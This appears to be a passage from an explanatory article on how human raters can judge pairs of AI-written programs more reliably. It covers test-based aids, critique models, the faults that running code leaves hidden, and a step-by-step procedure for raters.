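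The plain version listed the five solutions. Another version first showed programmers two tests, each consisting of an input and a proposed output, and asked whether a correct program should pass. It then removed the solutions that contradicted their answers. On average, programmers were right 40 percent of the time with the plain list and 84 percent after judging the tests. They also found the version with tests less demanding.

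The researchers had made sure that each test would catch one or two of the wrong solutions, an advantage that tests might not have in ordinary use. Having fewer solutions to choose from also made a lucky guess more likely. Even so, the study shows that being able to run code isn't enough to judge it correctly. Of the programmers using the plain list, two wrote tests that missed the fault in the solution they chose, and another didn't run any code.

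A third version of the assistant gave programmers only the input and asked them for the correct output. With this version, programmers were right 64 percent of the time, not significantly better than with the plain list. One problem was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone correctly accepted 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 when the assistant proposed it, but half of the programmers said 3 when they had to supply the answer themselves. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might therefore also have accepted a test that wrongly proposed 3.

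The idea would suit pairwise judgements well, because software can run both programs on many inputs and pick out one where the outputs differ. For the message previews on a locked phone, it would pick out an input of zero, and a rater who doesn't know Python could say which function handles it correctly. This doesn't work if both programs make the same mistake, because their outputs will then agree.

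Another aid is a written critique. In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that pointed out errors in code. OpenAI trained it on AI-written programs in which people had inserted and described bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers 63 percent of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms.

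A newer approach lets the AI model use the program before reporting faults. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, a model checked whether particular features of computer games worked. It recognised 71.1 percent of the broken features when it could play the game and 63.0 percent when it could only inspect the code. It recognised working features about equally well either way (92.1 and 91.0 percent). A rater could use such a model's list of suspected faults to decide where to look. But the model missed more than a quarter of the broken features even when it could play the game, so an empty list doesn't mean that the program works.

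Raters also have to judge whether any aid they are given is correct. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a statement in the code about what should be true at that point, such as that a function never returns more messages than the user asked for. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. It is therefore safer for an organiser to give raters a concrete input that makes the program fail, which they can try themselves, than to present AI-written explanations as established facts.

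### What a run still hides

#### Rare inputs

If a fault affects 2 percent of inputs and a rater tries five at random, the rater has about a 10 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.98⁵). A 95 percent chance would take 149 random inputs. Raters do better if they choose inputs that often cause trouble, such as zero, an empty list or a very long name. The students in the study by Wen and colleagues missed many faults because they mostly tried simple inputs.

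Small tests also hide differences in speed. Two programs will both seem instant when sorting ten records, though one might take hours to sort ten million.

#### Security

An insecure program usually behaves normally until somebody attacks it. In the CodePrefBench pair that looked up a running process, running the code would reveal the danger only if the rater entered a command instead of a number. Few raters will think to try this, and a login page that works perfectly may reassure them. Judging security requires a reader who knows security, an automatic code checker, or both.

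#### Maintainability

Running a program doesn't show how hard it will be for someone else to change later. Follow-up requests provide a little evidence, because many BigCodeArena users asked for extra features in later messages, and a model that had written tangled code might have struggled to add them. But these requests only test whether the model can extend its own program, not whether a person can. Models on BigCodeArena are also told to put everything in one file and rewrite the whole program for each change, which most professional teams don't do. Votes there are therefore little evidence of how well a model would organise a large project.

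#### Failures of the test environment

A program can fail because the sandbox lacks a library, blocks access to the internet or stops a slow calculation. A user who sees an error message on one side will naturally vote for the other. In AutoCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues instruct the AI judge not to penalise failures caused by the environment and to examine the code instead. Human voters need the same instruction, and some help in telling these failures from errors in the code.

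Discarding every failed run hides the many failures that are the model's fault. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* used only pairs in which both applications had been built successfully. This produced clean data for comparing judges, but a leaderboard based on such pairs would favour a model whose programs often fail but look good when they work. An organiser can rerun a failed program in a second environment and count the failure against the model only if it happens there too.

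### A procedure for raters

An organiser could give raters instructions like these, and about ten minutes per pair:

1. Read the prompt and list what the program must do before looking at either output. Add two or three unusual situations that it should handle.
2. Run both programs without changing them. If one fails, read the error message. If the cause is the environment, fix it for both programs or report the problem.
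3. Use both programs for the main task, with the same inputs in the same order.
4. Try the unusual situations on both. Useful ones include nothing, zero, one item, very many items, text where the program expects a number, and pressing a button twice.
5. Check the results against something other than the program, such as a calculation by hand. A neat table can contain wrong numbers.
6. Read the parts of the code that handle passwords, payments, files or anything a user types. If you don't know what to look for, say so.
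7. Compare appearance and ease of use last, unless the prompt was mainly about design.

Listing the requirements first matters because a polished program can make a rater forget what it leaves out. For the message previews, the list would include a user who wants no previews, so the rater would know to try zero.

The rater then chooses an answer:

| What the rater found | Answer |
|---|---|
| Only one program does what the prompt requires | That program |
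| Both work, but one is better in a way that matters for the task | The better program |
| Both work, and no remaining difference matters | Tie |
| Neither is usable | Both bad |
| The environment prevented a fair test, or the choice depends on something the rater can't judge | Cannot tell |

Raters need a separate "cannot tell" button because they may otherwise use "tie" for differences they couldn't check. The button alone wouldn't have helped the CodePrefBench developers, who were confident even when they missed a vulnerability. It should work better with a question about what the rater tested, such as "Did you check what happens if a user enters a command?" An organiser can send the pairs marked "cannot tell" to a specialist, or repair the environment and have someone judge them again.

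Since an arena can't expect its visitors to spend ten minutes on a vote, it can pay a few experts to follow the procedure on a random sample of pairs. It can also run hidden tests on the same programs and publish how often the visitors' votes agree with the experts and with the test results. If the visitors agree with the experts but both often choose programs that fail the tests, the procedure needs better edge cases.
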